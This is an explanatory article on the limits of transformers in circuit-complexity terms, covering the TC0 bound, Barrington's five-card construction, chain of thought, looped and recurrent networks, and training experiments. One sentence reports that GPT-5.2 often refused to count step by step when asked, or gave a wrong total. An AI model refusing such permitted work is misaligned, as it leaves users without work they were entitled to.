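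Real networks have less precision than the theorem allows, because they store each number in 16 or 32 bits however long the input is. When the input length n is large enough, these numbers cannot represent a weight of 1/n, so attention cannot spread evenly over all positions. According to a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer with a constant number of bits can recognise only problems in AC0, which does not even contain parity. The same holds at any precision if each attention head can attend to only one position.

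The bound also assumes that the number of layers does not grow with n and that the network's size is at most polynomial in n. The vectors can therefore get longer as the input does, up to polynomial length. The survey cites a proof that transformers with polynomially long vectors can solve every problem in TC0. Transformers with vectors of fixed length and precision cannot, so for them a task's membership in TC0 means only that the bound does not rule it out.

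The bound also concerns a single pass only, so it does not cover a network that reads back its own output.

If TC0 and NC1 differ, as most theorists believe but nobody has proved, then no transformer of this kind solves an NC1-complete task at every input length. Chiang contrasts two tasks on logical formulas. Transformers can check whether a formula's brackets match, but working out whether the formula is true is NC1-complete. Connectivity in an undirected graph is at least as hard as any problem in NC1, so it is also out of reach if the classes differ. Formula evaluation and connectivity are both in NC, so the important boundary for a single pass is the one between TC0 and NC1, and P-complete problems lie far beyond it.

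### Shuffling five cards

The standard example of an NC1-complete task is the five-card problem, whose full form is to combine a list of shuffles into one. We can write a shuffle as five digits, where the first digit gives the new place of the first card, the second digit gives the new place of the second card, and so on. For example, 21345 swaps the first two cards, and 23451 moves the first four cards one place along and the last card to the front.

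A single processor would apply the shuffles one at a time, but many processors can combine them in pairs, as in the addition tree, because the grouping does not affect the result. Take the list 21345, 23451, 13245, 12354. The first two combine to 32451, because the first card goes to place 2 and then to place 3, and so on for the others. The last two combine to 13254. Combining these results gives 23541, so the card that starts on top ends in second place. There are only 120 shuffles of five cards, so a processor can look up each combination in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A list of 1,024 shuffles takes ten rounds, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so the problem is in NC1.

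Barrington's theorem states that every problem in NC1 reduces to this one. The proof turns a circuit into a list of instructions such as "if input bit 7 is 1, apply this shuffle; otherwise, apply that one". The list computes a gate if its shuffles combine to a certain five-cycle (a shuffle that, repeated, takes each card through all five places) when the gate outputs 1, and leave every card in place when it outputs 0. For a NOT gate, we take the list for the gate's input and add the reverse of the five-cycle at the end. The new list leaves every card in place when the input is 1 and produces the reversed five-cycle when the input is 0.

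Suppose the list for an AND gate's first input produces 23451 when that input is 1, and the list for the second produces 31524 when that input is 1. To compute the gate, we apply the first list, the second, the reverse of the first, and the reverse of the second. If either input is 0, that input's list and its reverse do nothing, so the other list cancels with its own reverse. If both are 1, the four shuffles combine to 35214, another five-cycle. Relabelling the places turns any five-cycle into any other, so the construction can continue at the next gate.

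Each level of AND gates makes the list four times as long, so a circuit of depth log n becomes a list of at most 4^(log n) = n² instructions, which is polynomial.

The construction fails with four cards because nesting the pattern "first, second, first reversed, second reversed" three levels deep always returns the cards to their original order. Mathematicians call a collection of moves solvable if such nesting always restores the original order after a fixed number of levels. Five is the smallest number of cards whose rearrangements are not solvable.

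### Shortcuts for simpler automata

Combining shuffles is one task a finite automaton can do. A finite automaton reads symbols one at a time and remembers only which of a fixed number of states it is in. The sets of strings such machines recognise are called regular languages. Chiang notes that every regular language is either NC1-complete or in a class inside TC0 whose circuits use gates that test divisibility instead of majority gates. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of every length for some automata but not for others.

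A shallow transformer can track a robot on a ring of 12 squares that obeys the commands "step" and "turn round". The order of the commands matters, but the network can find the robot's final square without following them in order. Two rounds of counting are enough, whether there are a thousand commands or a million. In the first round, the network counts the turns before each step, and whether that count is odd or even gives the step's direction. In the second, it counts the steps in each direction and subtracts. For step, step, turn, step, turn, step, the moves are +1, +1, −1 and +1, so the robot ends two squares from its start.

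*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) named such methods "shortcuts". It uses Krohn-Rhodes theory, a branch of algebra that breaks any automaton into simple parts stacked in layers, to build transformers whose depth depends on the automaton but not on the input length. It also found that gradient training discovers shortcuts, which supported the idea that shallow networks can replace long sequential computations.

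Later results were less favourable. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that trained shortcuts work at the lengths seen in training and fail beyond them. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) found that transformers trained to combine permutations learn largely separate solutions for each sequence length. Such a network has not learned the tree or any other general method.

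Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026) applied this distinction to vision in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*. Movements in a plane form a solvable group, but rotations in three dimensions do not, because they include a copy of A5, the 60 shuffles of five cards that an even number of swaps can produce. The researchers fitted a linear map for each type of movement in frozen vision models, then applied the maps up to 20 times in a row to predict how the model would represent the moved object. The error for three-dimensional rotations was about 6 to 18 times the error for translations, and deeper models did no better.

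The connection with Barrington's theorem is loose, though. The vision model receives one picture of the final position and does not need to combine the moves that led there. The maps also fitted rotations badly after a single move, explaining 32% of the variation for one rotation compared with 79% for one translation. Composition can't account for that poor fit, since only one move was involved.

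### Depth that grows with log n

The tree for five cards needs one round for each doubling of the list, so a transformer whose depth grows in proportion to log n should be able to follow it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that 4⌈log n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to recognize any regular language on inputs of length n, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each block of the input has a small table that gives the automaton's final state for every possible starting state, and each round merges the tables of neighbouring blocks. This version needs a separate network for each length, but another version uses one set of weights for all lengths by repeating the same eight layers.

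Merrill and Sabharwal also study connectivity in directed and undirected graphs. They repeatedly square a reachability table, the same method that puts connectivity in NC2. The first table has a 1 in row i and column j if i and j are the same node or an edge leads from i to j. The next table has a 1 there if, for some node k, the first table has a 1 in both row i, column k and row k, column j. This is matrix multiplication of the table by itself, with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition. Each squaring doubles the distance covered, so three squarings find the path along a line of nine nodes, where message passing needs eight layers.

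The transformer gets n² tokens, one for each entry in the table, and n³ blank tokens as working space, one for each triple (i, k, j). In one layer, each blank token looks up the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both are 1. In the next layer, the token for (i, j) averages over its n blank tokens, and an average above zero means a path exists from i to j. These two layers repeat ⌈log n⌉ times. Another 18 layers identify which token stands for which triple and read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log n⌉ layers.

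By these formulas, 32 layers are enough for regular languages on strings of 64 symbols and for connectivity on graphs of 128 nodes. With 80 layers, the limits rise to about 262,000 symbols and 2 billion nodes. But connectivity needs about 2.1 million blank tokens for 128 nodes and would need about 10^28 for 2 billion, so sequence length limits the method long before the number of layers does.

Extra width cannot replace the extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a fixed-depth transformer remains in TC0 even when the size of its vectors or the number of its blank tokens grows polynomially with the input length. A transformer of logarithmic depth still cannot solve P-complete problems unless NC equals P.

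### Training on shuffles

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether training finds solutions of this depth. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 elements of A5. At every position, the network had to output the combination of all the shuffles so far. For each network size, they recorded the last position where the best run was still at least 95% accurate.

For transformers with vectors of 512 numbers and 6 to 24 layers, the results closely fit the line d = 4.8·log n − 15.8 (r² = 0.93), where d is the number of layers and n is the length reached. The table compares this line with the lengths that the general construction guarantees.

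| Layers | Length guaranteed for any regular language | Length reached on A5 after training (fitted line) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 23 |
| 12 | 2 | 55 |
| 18 | 8 | 132 |
| 24 | 16 | 313 |

The trained networks do much better than the construction, which uses layers for bookkeeping and has to work for every regular language. But the required depth grows at a similar rate in both, with each doubling of the input length adding about five layers in the experiment and four in the theory.

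To test the effect of width, the researchers kept six layers and varied vector length from 128 to 1,024 numbers. Each doubling of vector length added only about seven shuffles to the length reached. If that trend continued, six layers would need vectors of about 2^49 numbers to match 24 layers. The trend is based on only four sizes, but it agrees with the theorem that width is a poor substitute for depth.

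The TC0 bound rules out only perfect accuracy, so a network that was right 99% of the time would not contradict it. For A5 we can strengthen the bound to rule out doing even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, because we can disguise any sequence as a random one. We insert a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, then merge each inserted shuffle into the neighbour next to it. This keeps the result the same but makes every shuffle in the list random. We also add a random shuffle at each end to disguise the result, and undo both afterwards. If a constant-depth circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random sequences, we could run it on many disguised copies and compare the answers, which would give a method that is almost always right on every sequence.

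So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a fixed-depth transformer should do no better than guessing (1 in 60) on long random sequences of elements of A5. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, took this limit from a 2013 result of Miles and Viola and tested it with small transformers on sequences of 8 to 128 elements. Without written intermediate steps, the networks' accuracy was high up to a certain length, then collapsed to the guessing level. Networks with more layers collapsed at longer lengths.

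Longer training does not seem to help much. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) trained an ordinary transformer on all 120 shuffles for 40,000 steps instead of the usual 5,000, and the model was still at chance on sequences longer than 8.

### Training on graphs

A transformer can fail at graph connectivity even on graphs it has enough layers to handle. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each node's vector starts as its row of the edge table. Attention multiplies three copies of the current table together, so each layer triples the distance covered instead of doubling it. A network with L layers can handle every graph whose connected nodes are at most 3^L edges apart, and they prove that it can do no better with nonnegative weights.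 In their experiments, two-layer networks gave reliable answers for pairs up to 9 edges apart and three-layer networks for pairs up to 27.

Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random graphs of 20 nodes got nearly every new random graph entirely right. They got almost none right when the graph was two separate chains of ten nodes each, although the longest path in such a chain has nine edges, which two layers can cover. The networks had learned to predict that two nodes are connected if both have many edges, a rule that works on most random graphs.

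The cause was the training data. Ye and colleagues prove, for the simplified network, that graphs with paths too long for its depth push training towards the edge-counting rule, while graphs within its reach push it towards multiplying the table. When they trained only on graphs within reach, both the simplified and the ordinary transformers learned the correct algorithm. This is an unusual case in which engineers can use the exact limit set by depth, and not only its rate of growth, to choose the training data.

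Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, asked how well TC0 and six other theories predict what transformers learn. They trained four-layer transformers on 19 tasks, with inputs of size 8 to 256 and up to 65,536 examples. They counted a task as learned if any run closed at least 90% of the gap between chance and perfect performance at the largest input size. The table shows some of the tasks.

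| Task | In TC0? | Learned by four layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Are more than half of the bits 1? | yes | yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | yes | no |
| Find the item at a given position | yes | yes |
| Do brackets match, if they nest at most four deep? | yes | yes |
| Add two binary numbers | yes | short numbers only |
| Look up an item, then use it for a second lookup | yes | only at size 8 |
| Does a graph contain a given edge? | yes | no |
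| Does a path connect two nodes? | no, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | no |

The networks failed on both tasks outside TC0, but they learned only 8 of the 17 inside it. Even the two failures that the theory predicted may have another cause. The networks failed to find paths in graphs of 8 nodes, where three squarings of the adjacency matrix are enough. Whether a task is in TC0 depends on how the circuits it needs grow with input size, so it cannot explain a failure on graphs this small.

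Parity is the clearest failure of training. On strings of eight bits, of which only 256 exist, the networks reached between 50% and 59% accuracy on their training examples. Altabaa and colleagues favour Hahn and Rofin's explanation that parity is hard to learn because changing any single bit changes the answer. For a function this sensitive, good settings of the weights are rare and isolated, so gradient descent seldom reaches them. The networks could learn to check for an edge once they received feedback on every edge and not only on the final answer.

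### Training on trees of majorities

Extra feedback also made the difference in an experiment on a task that is in NC1 and may lie outside TC0. In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) used trees in which each node above the bottom level takes the majority value of its three children. The network has to compute the value at the top from the bits at the bottom. A proof that this task is outside TC0 would separate TC0 from NC1. For layered tasks like this one, limits on depth have been proved only for circuits without negation. Such circuits need exponential size to compute some alternating trees of ANDs and ORs if they have one level fewer than the tree. Transformers have negative weights, so those proofs do not apply to them.

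The researchers trained a separate four-layer transformer for each tree size and tested it on new trees of the same size. They compared it with a small network that received only the number of 1s. In a second version, they marked the end of each subtree in the input and also trained the transformer to output the majority value of every subtree.

| Bits at the bottom | Levels | Transformer | Network given only the total | Transformer trained on subtrees too |
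|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 3 | 79.7% | 80.0% | 99.96% |
| 81 | 4 | 75.8% | 75.7% | 99.4% |
| 243 | 5 | 70.7% | 70.6% | 77.2% |
| 729 | 6 | 68.4% | 68.3% | 68.7% |

Without the extra feedback, the transformer was no better than a network that had no information about the tree, and shuffling the bits did not change its accuracy. Marking the subtrees without training on their values also made no difference. At 27 and 81 bits, four layers were clearly enough, and the failure came from training.

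With feedback, the network succeeded on trees of up to four levels, with a small gain at five and none at six, which looks like one level of the tree per layer. But on six-level trees it scored only 53% on the subtrees, most of which are groups of just three bits. It had enough layers for those, so its failure on the largest trees probably came at least partly from training.

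## What changes when the network may take more steps?

The TC0 bound covers only a single pass, but most language models now write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token becomes input for another pass through all the layers. A model with 40 layers that writes 1,000 tokens therefore applies 40,000 layers one after another.

### One token for each gate

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate any polynomial-size circuit by writing one token per gate. The network's weights store the circuit's wiring. The vector for position i contains the type of gate i + 1 and the positions of its inputs. Attention fetches the values at those positions, the feedforward layer applies the gate, and the network writes the result as the next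 token.

One example is a circuit that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Positions 1 and 2 hold the inputs, which here are 1 and 0, and the gates are numbered from 3.

| Gate | Type and inputs | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | NOT of 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT of 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | AND of 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 6 | AND of 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 7 | OR of 5 and 6 | 1, 0 | 1 |

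Parallel processors could evaluate gates 3 and 4 together, then 5 and 6, then 7, in three rounds. The chain takes five tokens. In this construction, the chain's length equals the number of gates, which is the work, regardless of the circuit's depth.

Because the weights contain the wiring, this proof needs a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used a single network for all lengths and had it imitate a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine: the symbol it wrote, its new state and the direction in which its head moved. To take the next step, the network needs the symbol under the head. Attention adds up all the moves so far, which gives the head's current cell. A second lookup finds the most recent step the machine took on that cell, and the token for that step contains the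 symbol. For example, if the head moves right, right and left, it is back on the cell where it was in step 2, so the network reads the symbol written in step 2. If the head has never been on the cell before, the network looks at the original input.

A transformer needs a chain of 10,000 tokens to simulate a machine that runs for 10,000 steps, whereas Ladner's circuit for a run of that length has 100 million blocks. With polynomially many tokens, a transformer can solve every problem in P, including the P-complete ones, but nothing outside P. This limit holds because an ordinary computer can reproduce a run with n input tokens and t written ones in about (n + t)² steps.

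### Chain length and complexity class

A short chain adds very little to what a transformer can compute. Suppose a model reads 1,024 tokens and writes 10 more, each a 0 or a 1. There are only 2^10 = 1,024 possible chains, so a circuit can test them all at once. It checks whether each token in a chain is the one the network would have written at that point, then reads the answer from the only chain that passes. In general, there are polynomially many possible chains of c·log n tokens, and the check has constant depth. Li and colleagues use this argument to show that such chains leave a transformer inside TC0, at least when its numbers have about log n bits and no exponent.

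| Tokens written | What a transformer can solve | Source |
|---|---|---|
| about log n | still only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| about n | every regular language, including the five-card problem | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| about n² | whether a path connects two nodes of a directed graph | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| polynomial in n | exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| unlimited | anything a computer can compute | Kolaitis and Sengupta |

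The chain lengths in the second and third rows are sufficient, but shorter chains may also work. A chain of n tokens can only do so much, since a computer can reproduce the whole run in roughly n² steps. The best known general algorithms for context-free languages, the kind that describe nested brackets and most programming languages, take longer than that. Unless a faster algorithm exists, some of these languages need longer chains.

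Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their constructions do not show that a transformer can learn to use the steps.

### Training with and without written steps

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 7, combining shuffles of five elements, squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime, and evaluating random circuits. They compared networks that wrote out the intermediate results with networks that did not. Writing out these results also gives a network more feedback during training, so they added a third condition, called "hint", in which the network had to predict the same results at the input positions but never read its predictions back.

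Networks that wrote out the chain did best on every task, and the gap was largest for shallow networks. On the shuffles, networks without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is chance level for a digit from 1 to 5. With a chain, even one layer was enough for the repeated squaring. The hint networks were trained to predict the same intermediate results, so extra information can't explain the difference. On addition modulo 7, which is in TC0, shallow networks with hints did well at moderate lengths and fell behind only on long inputs.

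The paper calls the last three tasks inherently serial, but only circuit evaluation is P-complete. Combining shuffles is in NC1. Cryptographers commonly assume that repeated squaring is hard, but they use enormous numbers, and the primes in the experiment were below 1,000. With primes this small, the results always fall into a cycle. Modulo 7, for example, squaring 3 repeatedly gives 2, 4, 2, 4. On long inputs, a network could therefore count the squarings and look up the answer, which puts the task in TC0. The networks without a chain still failed on it, so their failure is not evidence that complexity classes predict what networks can do.

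Later experiments found the same contrast on other tasks. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to decide whether a path connects two nodes in directed graphs with 5 to 35 nodes. The networks were perfect at every size with a chain, but without one they did no better than guessing on all but the smallest graphs. Small transformers also failed to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits directly, but succeeded with a chain. Multiplication is in TC0, so the chain helped even on a task that the complexity classes don't rule out doing in a single pass.

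### How short can a chain be?

Every extra token takes time and money, so engineers try to shorten chains of thought. Amiri and colleagues proved limits on how short these chains can get, without relying on unproven separations between complexity classes. Their proofs assume hard attention, in which each attention head reads only the position with the highest attention score.

For parity, the proof fixes some of the input bits in a way that restricts the attention heads, so that each vector in the network depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. Suppose 900,000 of a million bits are still free, and fixing 200 of them is enough to determine any one written token. Fixing at most 200,000 bits then determines a whole chain of 1,000 tokens, including the answer. That leaves 700,000 bits free, and flipping any one of them changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer must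 be wrong for some inputs. With these numbers, the chain needs at least 4,500 tokens, and the minimum grows in proportion to the input length.

The same method shows that computing the middle digit of a product or the median of a list takes a chain at least proportional in length to the input. Amiri and colleagues also found chains that match all these bounds, up to a logarithmic factor for multiplication. For a regular language, a hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the language is in AC0 and a chain of linear length otherwise.

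Real transformers use soft attention, which can average over many positions, and parity is in TC0, so in principle they might manage with much shorter chains. In training, on strings of up to 500 bits, the networks learned parity when the chain gave a running result after every bit or about every third bit, but failed with sparser chains. It is an open problem whether soft attention allows much shorter chains that training can find. The bounds hold only for the worst case.

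Some of the benefit might come from having extra positions to compute in, rather than from what the model writes there. Amiri and colleagues proved that a hard-attention transformer cannot compute parity if it writes only dots before its answer, even polynomially many. In their experiments, dots helped much less than real steps, even when there were many more dots than input bits.

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) assumes a different limit on a single pass. If the text is cut at any point, the computation after the cut can use only a short summary of the earlier part, prepared in advance, and a few tokens that it picks out from that part. If the summary and the number of tokens stay constant as the text grows, deciding whether most of n bits are 1 requires a chain of length proportional to n, because no constant number of bits can hold a count up to n.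 Finding two numbers that, added to a given third, make a multiple of some m also requires a chain of length proportional to n. Deciding whether a path exists in a graph requires one proportional to the number of edges.

Some hard tasks, though, need only a short chain of tokens. In pointer chasing, each entry of a table gives the position of the next entry to read. Following ten pointers takes ten tokens, whether the table has a hundred entries or a million.

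The researchers then tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two commercial language models, on 500 problems at each of six sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning off or at the minimum setting, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect, and its token use grew roughly in proportion to the problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on two of the tasks at size 101, and its accuracy on the majority task still fell to about 75%.

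A model whose written reasoning grows linearly with input size may need fewer words than it writes. When the researchers turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and asked for a visible chain of thought of a fixed length, 200 words were enough for near-perfect results at size 101 on the matching and path tasks, but 50 or 100 were not. On the majority task, GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or jumped straight to a wrong total.

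The two theories also differ on which tasks are hard. In Tomlinson and colleagues' model, parity is easy because a one-bit summary is enough, and majority is hard. But the four-layer transformers that Altabaa and colleagues trained learned majority in a single pass and could not learn parity. A lower bound on chain length is only as reliable as its assumption about what one pass can do, and neither theory's assumption fits all trained networks.

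### Repeating the same layers

A model can also take more steps without generating intermediate tokens. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the input while the number of weights stays the same. Each pass through the block updates all positions at once, whereas chain of thought adds one token at a time.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows which problems transformers can solve with more rounds of looping when they also get polynomially many blank tokens as working space. Let TC^d be the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve in depth proportional to (log n)^d, where n is the input length. Without loops, padded transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^0. With about (log n)^d rounds, they solve exactly those in TC^d. Together these classes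 make up NC, so padded transformers whose number of rounds is polynomial in log n solve exactly the problems in NC.

As in the construction for connectivity, each blank token examines one combination of positions, and later layers combine the results. TC0 can also be defined using logical statements about positions, such as "some 1 has a 0 after it", including claims about a majority of pairs. Each statement involves only a fixed number of positions at a time, so polynomially many blank tokens are enough. With loops, the transformer can also translate its input into a deeper circuit and evaluate that circuit in the blank tokens.

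According to the theorem, padding alone is enough for parity, which seems to conflict with the result about dots. The two results involve different kinds of attention. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can average over all positions tied for the highest relevance, and a network counts by averaging. Trained transformers with soft attention could average too, but the dots helped them little in the experiments by Amiri and colleagues.

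*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that the upper bounds for looped transformers still hold when the network may differ from one input length to the next, as long as a program with very little memory can construct it.

The length of a gate-by-gate chain of written tokens grows with the total work in a computation, while the number of rounds in a looped transformer grows with the parallel time. For a circuit with 1,000 levels of 1,000 gates, the chain needs a million tokens, written one after another. A looped transformer that has the gates laid out in its blank tokens can evaluate a whole level in each round, so it needs about a thousand rounds but at least a million positions. For the five-card problem with 1,024 shuffles, the chain needs about a thousand tokens, and the looped transformer needs some multiple of ten rounds. Looping saves much less on a P-complete problem,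 because the number of rounds has to grow faster than any power of log n unless NC equals P.

Written chains have their own advantage because a model can choose tokens at random. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that this allows randomised approximate counting, while looping is better for efficient parallel computation.

The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Saunshi and colleagues that compared two language models, one with a block of 12 layers applied twice and the other with 24 separate layers. Both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model averaged 34.3 on mathematical word problems, against 29.3 for the other, but was slightly worse at predicting text. Two rounds are far too few to test a theorem about growth with log n. Le and colleagues also warn against crediting the rounds alone.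 Saunshi and colleagues proved that m rounds can reproduce m written steps, but their network also needs m extra positions, longer vectors and more attention heads.

Taking more steps does not always add depth. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps. According to a theorem in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, if the network that removes the noise is in TC0 and the output has a fixed size, the model can solve only problems in TC0, however many steps it takes. The error shrinks in proportion to d/T, where d is the dimension of the output and T is the number of steps. A fixed number of steps is therefore accurate enough for inputs of any length, and running a TC0 network a fixed number of times is still a TC0 computation. The theorem does not apply if the output grows with the input or if the network is badly trained.

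### One long chain or many short ones

A third way to use more computation is to run many chains in parallel and take the most common answer. This is faster than running one long chain because the chains do not depend on one another. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* holds that progress on many important tasks, including reasoning and predicting physical systems, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation.

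A chain of about log n tokens is no more powerful than a TC0 circuit. A vote over polynomially many such chains adds one more majority gate, so the result is still in TC0. Random choices don't help, because for each input length some fixed list of random bits works for all inputs, and the circuit can contain that list. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, voting over chains this short cannot solve the five-card problem.

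Guessing the intermediate steps in many short chains can take far more computation than working through them in one long chain. Suppose each short chain guesses which of five positions the top card is in after each of 20 shuffles, and a checker then tests all 20 steps at once. Only one of the 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible guesses is right, whereas a single chain that tracks the card needs 20 tokens. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove an exponential gap between one long chain and many short ones for deciding connectivity on certain distributions of graphs. Their experiments on models trained from scratch and on large reasoning models support this result.

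However, graph connectivity and the five-card problem are both in NC. The gap arises because the short chains are independent. Processors can combine shuffles in pairs quickly because they pass on their results, but chains combined only by a final vote can't use each other's intermediate results. An exponential advantage for one long chain over independent short ones therefore doesn't show that a problem is inherently sequential, because parallel workers that communicate might solve it quickly.

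Experiments on mathematics problems mostly favour longer chains. Aggarwal and Welleck's *L1* (2025) found that voting was almost always worse than a longer chain when both used the same number of tokens. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* cites this result and a similar one on graduate-level science questions, where voting levelled off while longer chains kept improving. It also cites a reinforcement learning experiment in which a network of 8 layers with 256 units each controlled a simulated humanoid better than one of 4 layers with 4,096 units each.

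But *L1* also found that voting helped every reasoning model it tested, in some cases by more than 10%. Independent chains are especially useful when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If each attempt at a proof succeeds one time in ten and a computer can check proofs, 20 independent attempts produce at least one correct proof about 88% of the time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* accepts that for problems harder than P, the total amount of computation matters more than whether it is sequential.

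The paper's claim that everyday tasks are inherently serial is also less well supported than the theorems behind it. One of its examples is school mathematics, because a word problem resembles an arithmetic circuit and evaluating such circuits is P-complete. But a typical word problem takes only a few steps, and if each intermediate result is used only once, the problem is a formula, and evaluating formulas is in NC1. Physical simulation is a stronger example, because idealised billiard balls can imitate any computer. Even there, the paper notes that its arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most practical instances or give a good enough approximation.

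### Learning to write the steps

In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Amiri and colleagues, the networks learned to copy chains that people had designed. Many reasoning models instead learn through reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically when such a reward is enough to teach a model useful intermediate steps.

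One task has two separate chains of n nodes each, with edges pointing one way. The input lists the edges in arbitrary order, followed by a starting node. The model writes nodes until it reaches the end of either chain, and it gets a reward if that end is on the same chain as the starting node. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can always give the right final node without writing intermediate nodes. When the model can write them, one layer is enough, because at each step the network only has to look up the edge that leaves the current node and write the node at its other end.

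The network could earn the same reward without this direct method, by moving back and forth along the right chain for thousands of tokens before reaching the correct end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training nevertheless leads to the direct method in polynomial time, provided enough of the training examples start near the end of a chain. The trained network then works from any starting point, including ones much further from the end than those in its training examples. Without enough of these easy examples, the network's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially many training steps.

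The easy examples matter because an untrained network writes nodes more or less at random. If the start is one edge from the end, the network will sometimes take that edge at once, and the reward strengthens that choice. But from a hundred edges away, a random walk reaches either end about equally often, so the reward gives almost no information about which steps were good.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer that uses a simplified form of attention and can write only nodes. Experiments with fewer restrictions, and with Qwen language models trained on mathematics problems, showed the same dependence on easy examples. In the work by Fetrat Qharabagh and colleagues on graph networks, a person had already broken each algorithm into local instructions, whereas here the reward was enough for the network to find the single instruction it needed. But that instruction is the same at every step,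 and the task, like graph connectivity, is in NC. It remains open whether a reward for the final answer could also teach a network to evaluate large circuits.

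## What is given up when a network is built to train in parallel?

A transformer writes its chain of thought one token at a time, but in training the whole text already exists, so it can predict every token from the ones before it in a single parallel pass. An ordinary recurrent network has to update its state once per token, in order, which leaves most of a modern chip idle. This is one of the main reasons transformers replaced recurrent networks in language modelling. In the paper that placed transformers in TC0, Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits, which they called the parallelism tradeoff.

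### The argument and its assumptions

The main argument is the same as for graph networks with few layers. If a network reads n tokens and answers in parallel time polynomial in log n, using polynomially many processors, then every yes-or-no problem it solves is in NC. So unless NC equals P, no choice of weights lets it solve a P-complete problem.

The bound applies only to a single forward pass, which produces one token, so a transformer trained in parallel can still solve P-complete problems by writing a long enough chain of thought.

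The network's numbers must also have a limited number of digits. *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1993) shows that a single weight with infinitely many digits can store a circuit for every input length, and that a recurrent network with about 1,000 units can read out the right circuit and run it. Given exponential time, such networks can recognise every language, including those that no computer can decide.

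Finally, the short parallel time must hold for every input of every length. If a parallel method is fast on most inputs but slow on a few, the network may still be doing something inherently sequential on those few.

A network that runs slowly on parallel hardware is not necessarily powerful. The loop with a running total, for example, is slow but can only add.

### Nonlinear recurrent networks

Siegelmann and Sontag also report their earlier result that a recurrent network of fixed size with rational weights can simulate any Turing machine, taking one step for each step of the machine. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, use the same idea of storing a whole stack of bits in one number.

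The number starts at 1, which represents an empty stack. To push a bit, the network halves the number and adds the bit. Pushing 0 gives 0.5, and then pushing 1 gives 1.25. The top bit is 1 exactly when the number is at least 1. To pop it, the network subtracts the top bit and doubles the result, which turns 1.25 back into 0.5. A few ReLUs can do all of this. Two stacks can represent a tape, with one holding the cells to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. To move the head, the network pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other.

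Every push adds a binary digit, so a stack of a thousand bits needs a thousand digits. If the number of digits may grow polynomially with the length of the input, a one-layer network of this kind can solve a P-complete problem. The network reads one symbol per step, so it runs for only n steps on an input of n symbols. Merrill and colleagues therefore pad the input with blank symbols to allow more steps, while Siegelmann and Sontag's network keeps running after the input ends.

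A state of only about log n bits can hold a few counters or positions but not a stack. A single processor with logarithmic memory can store this state and update it step by step, so the problems the network can solve are in L, and hence in NC. They include some of the hardest problems in L. One is to follow a path through a graph in which each node has at most one outgoing edge, every edge leads to a higher-numbered node, and the input lists the edges in order of their starting nodes. If the edges are 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 4→6 and 5→7 and the path starts at node 1, the network moves to 3, then 5, then 7 as it reads, and only has to remember the current node.

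Every problem in L reduces to this one by a highly parallel translation. The best known circuits for it have depth proportional to (log n)². Whether any L-hard problem has shallower circuits is a long-standing open question.

### Combining linear updates in a tree

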